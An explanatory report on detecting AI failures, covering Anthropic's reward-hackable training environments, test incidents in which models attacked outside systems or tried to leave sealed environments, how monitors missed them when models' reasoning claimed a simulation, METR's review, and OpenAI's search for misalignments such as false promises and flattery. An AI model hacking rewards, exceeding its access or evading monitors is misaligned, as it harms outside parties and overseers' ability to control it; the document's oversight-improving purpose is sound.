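People who see many false alarms tend to examine the next one less carefully, which is known as alert fatigue. Suppose a reviewer at the insurer receives 200 flags a day, two of which are real. Spending five minutes on each would take nearly 17 hours, more than twice her eight-hour day. If she dismissed every flag without reading it, she would be right 99% of the time but miss both real problems, and a manager who measured only her accuracy would think she was doing well.

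Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. These environments are simulated tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. Some let the model earn the reward by cheating, and the company's software flags them for people to judge. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month. In that time it flagged more than 10% of those in use and put them back only after repairs.

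In some cases, reviewers had dismissed valid flags as false positives, so the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects such gaps may have contributed to the break-ins. In an experiment, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and in simulations this model attacked outside systems in ways that the company's ordinary models did not. The experiment is good evidence that a lot of this training can cause such behaviour, but it can't show whether the few environments that slipped through caused the real incidents.

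Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It also wants the environments' owners to help make the flags more precise, because stricter criteria alone would make every false flag take longer to dismiss.

The insurer could ask reviewers to record a reason for each dismissal and have a second person reread a random sample. If the second reader finds three valid flags among 300 sampled dismissals, about 1% of dismissals are wrong, or about ten missed failures a week if reviewers dismiss 1,000 flags weekly. Staff could also add a few known failures to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. Grouping flags by likely cause saves time because one person can judge 30 related flags together.

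The most effective remedy is to monitor for events that rarely happen in normal work. Anthropic has classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks. When it ran them on the first three incidents, they flagged more than 40% of the model's steps in each. They would also have flagged ordinary hacking exercises, because they reacted to the task instructions before the model had done anything, so the company does not use them in cybersecurity tests. Its new monitor looks for attempts to leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access, which should almost never occur in a sealed test.

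### What Anthropic changed

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Three of the four incidents involved a single run each, and a company that reviews one run in ten has a 90% chance of missing an incident like that. The fourth involved four runs, and at the same review rate the chance of missing all of them would be 66%.

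After the July search, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before the system carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a version of the classifier for them. By September, it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents. The runs behind the four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so an alert could have cut them short even if it took an hour to reach someone.

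Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must now commit to similar practices. Before each evaluation, they should verify that the environment is sealed and the task is solvable, since a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round the rules. In October, Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

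These measures take a lot of engineering time. Even before the incidents, the company had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had paused most new product features. Few deployers could do the same, but most don't need to because they don't run millions of tests on unreleased models.

### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Anthropic also tested whether two of its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One, called auto mode, checks each action an agent proposes in products such as Claude Code and can deny it. The other, part of the company's offline monitoring, reads transcripts afterwards.

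| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have denied | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, but about 50% without the model's reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Would have flagged the incident, but only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

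The last column shows that access to a model's reasoning can help or hinder a monitor. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, so the monitor classed its actions as permitted. With the internal research model, the monitor needed the reasoning because it had no sign of harm without it. A careful organisation would run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, at roughly twice the cost, and investigate if either version raises a flag.

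Anthropic made the same mistake as the monitor in July, when it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had written that their targets were simulated. It later replayed the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. Anthropic could correct its account only because it had kept the complete transcripts.

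### METR's review

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and training. Based on examples left out of the public version of the report, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

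The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing. They also assessed how things stood in July, before most of the changes described above. METR has since agreed to investigate the four incidents with much wider access, including other transcripts and employees, who may share confidential information. That investigation should test the new monitoring better.

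### New tests from old failures

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the risk of the break-ins. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no permitted solution. It has now built one with a simulated internet. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

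These figures are useful for comparing models but not for predicting how often such failures will occur in practice. The program that runs the test tries to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

Replaying a logged run can also show how close a near miss came to something worse. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original outcome may have been mostly luck. If a system stopped by itself, an organisation should try such a replay before rating the incident as low severity for that reason.

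Organisations can use known cases to test monitors as well as models. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI described in October 2026 how it tests its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them. Anthropic reports that its new controls blocked every case in its October report. Staff who build a control after studying a set of cases will make it work on those cases, so it is wise to hold some back for the final check.

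### Looking for failures that nobody specified

All these monitors check for something that somebody has described in advance. Clio, which Anthropic presented in 2024, was an early attempt to monitor without such a description. A language model summarised each conversation without private details, and software grouped similar summaries so that staff could look at patterns without reading the conversations. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules.

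*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method used at OpenAI that starts from users' reactions. Reasoning models searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, using only conversations from users whose settings allowed this. They then assessed whether something the assistant did might have caused the change, quoted the evidence and rated the severity from 0 to 7. Finally, models grouped the problems by theme.

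Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. This signal is useful but weak. If 2% of the other conversations contained a violation, about 4% of those in which the mood worsened would. The judges' second look is essential because the remaining 96% would contain no violation.

In one conversation, the assistant promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, the assistant answered an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro with code that deleted whole rows, and the mistake became clear only when the user complained about the lost data. A third assistant asked the same follow-up question in eight consecutive messages. Each message was harmless on its own, so a grader that judged them one at a time would probably have passed them all.

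To check the method, Sheahan compared the themes for three models with what people already knew about them. The judges found, for example, that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. This is good evidence that the method picks up real patterns, though it doesn't show how many failures were new to OpenAI. In a separate test of the judges, GPT-5 matched human experts' labels better than the older models o3 and o1 did, and the models available in December 2026 would probably do better still.

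The method can miss failures that please the user. Such a search could have raised few flags about the GPT-4o update that flattered people. A customer who believes a wrong refusal will not sound upset either. Organisations therefore still need to check some cases at random.

The insurer could use a simple version of these methods. Each week, software could group the drafts that handlers corrected and customers' complaints by what people wrote about them, and a person could look at any group that was new or growing. The amendment fault led to about 15 extra corrections a week, so a group of corrections that all mentioned amendments would have stood out in the first week or two, even though nobody had thought to give amendments their own field.

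### Measuring progress, and how the measures mislead

The share of AI use that is monitored is the easiest measure to calculate, but a company can monitor 98% of its runs and leave out the 2% with the most dangerous permissions. Anthropic's security work in the spring of 2026 covered its internal coding agents but left out tests, especially those in other companies' environments. This measure of coverage also excludes systems missing from the inventory, and a team can raise it by attaching a monitor that almost never flags anything. A list of unmonitored systems and their permissions is harder to misread.

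Average time to detection can rise when monitoring improves, because the average leaves out failures that nobody has found. Suppose a company finds three failures after one, two and three days, an average of two. It then searches its old logs and finds two more, after 72 and 210 days, and the average rises to about 58 days. A target for this average would give managers a reason not to search. Teams can also shorten the measured time by counting from the first complaint instead of from the failure. The company should therefore report its slowest cases individually and keep the results of special searches separate.

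Another common measure is the share of failures that the company found itself. If it found five of ten serious failures and outsiders found the rest, the share is 50%. If staff also record 40 trivial faults that they noticed themselves, the share rises to 90%. Making complaints harder to file would also raise it. Anthropic could truthfully say that it found all four break-ins itself, but its routine monitoring had caught none of them, and it began searching only after a competitor's disclosure. The "found through" field on the incident form should therefore distinguish routine monitoring from special searches.

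None of these measures includes the failures that nobody has found, but a company can estimate their number if it has two separate ways of finding failures. Suppose the insurer's automated review finds 40 wrong drafts in a month, random human checks and appeals find 25, and ten are on both lists. The human checks and appeals therefore found a quarter of the 40 drafts that the automated review found. If they also found a quarter of all wrong drafts, the total is 25 × 4 = 100. The two methods together found 55, so about 45 remain unknown. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same easy cases, which is likely when a model and a person read the same text.

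The number of repeat failures shows whether repairs last, provided staff recognise repeats. A team can keep the number low by logging each recurrence under a new name, or by leaving the original record open so that later failures don't count as repeats. Engineers can also adjust a prompt until it passes the saved test cases without fixing the fault. Someone outside the team should decide what counts as a repeat and test each repair on cases the engineers have not seen.
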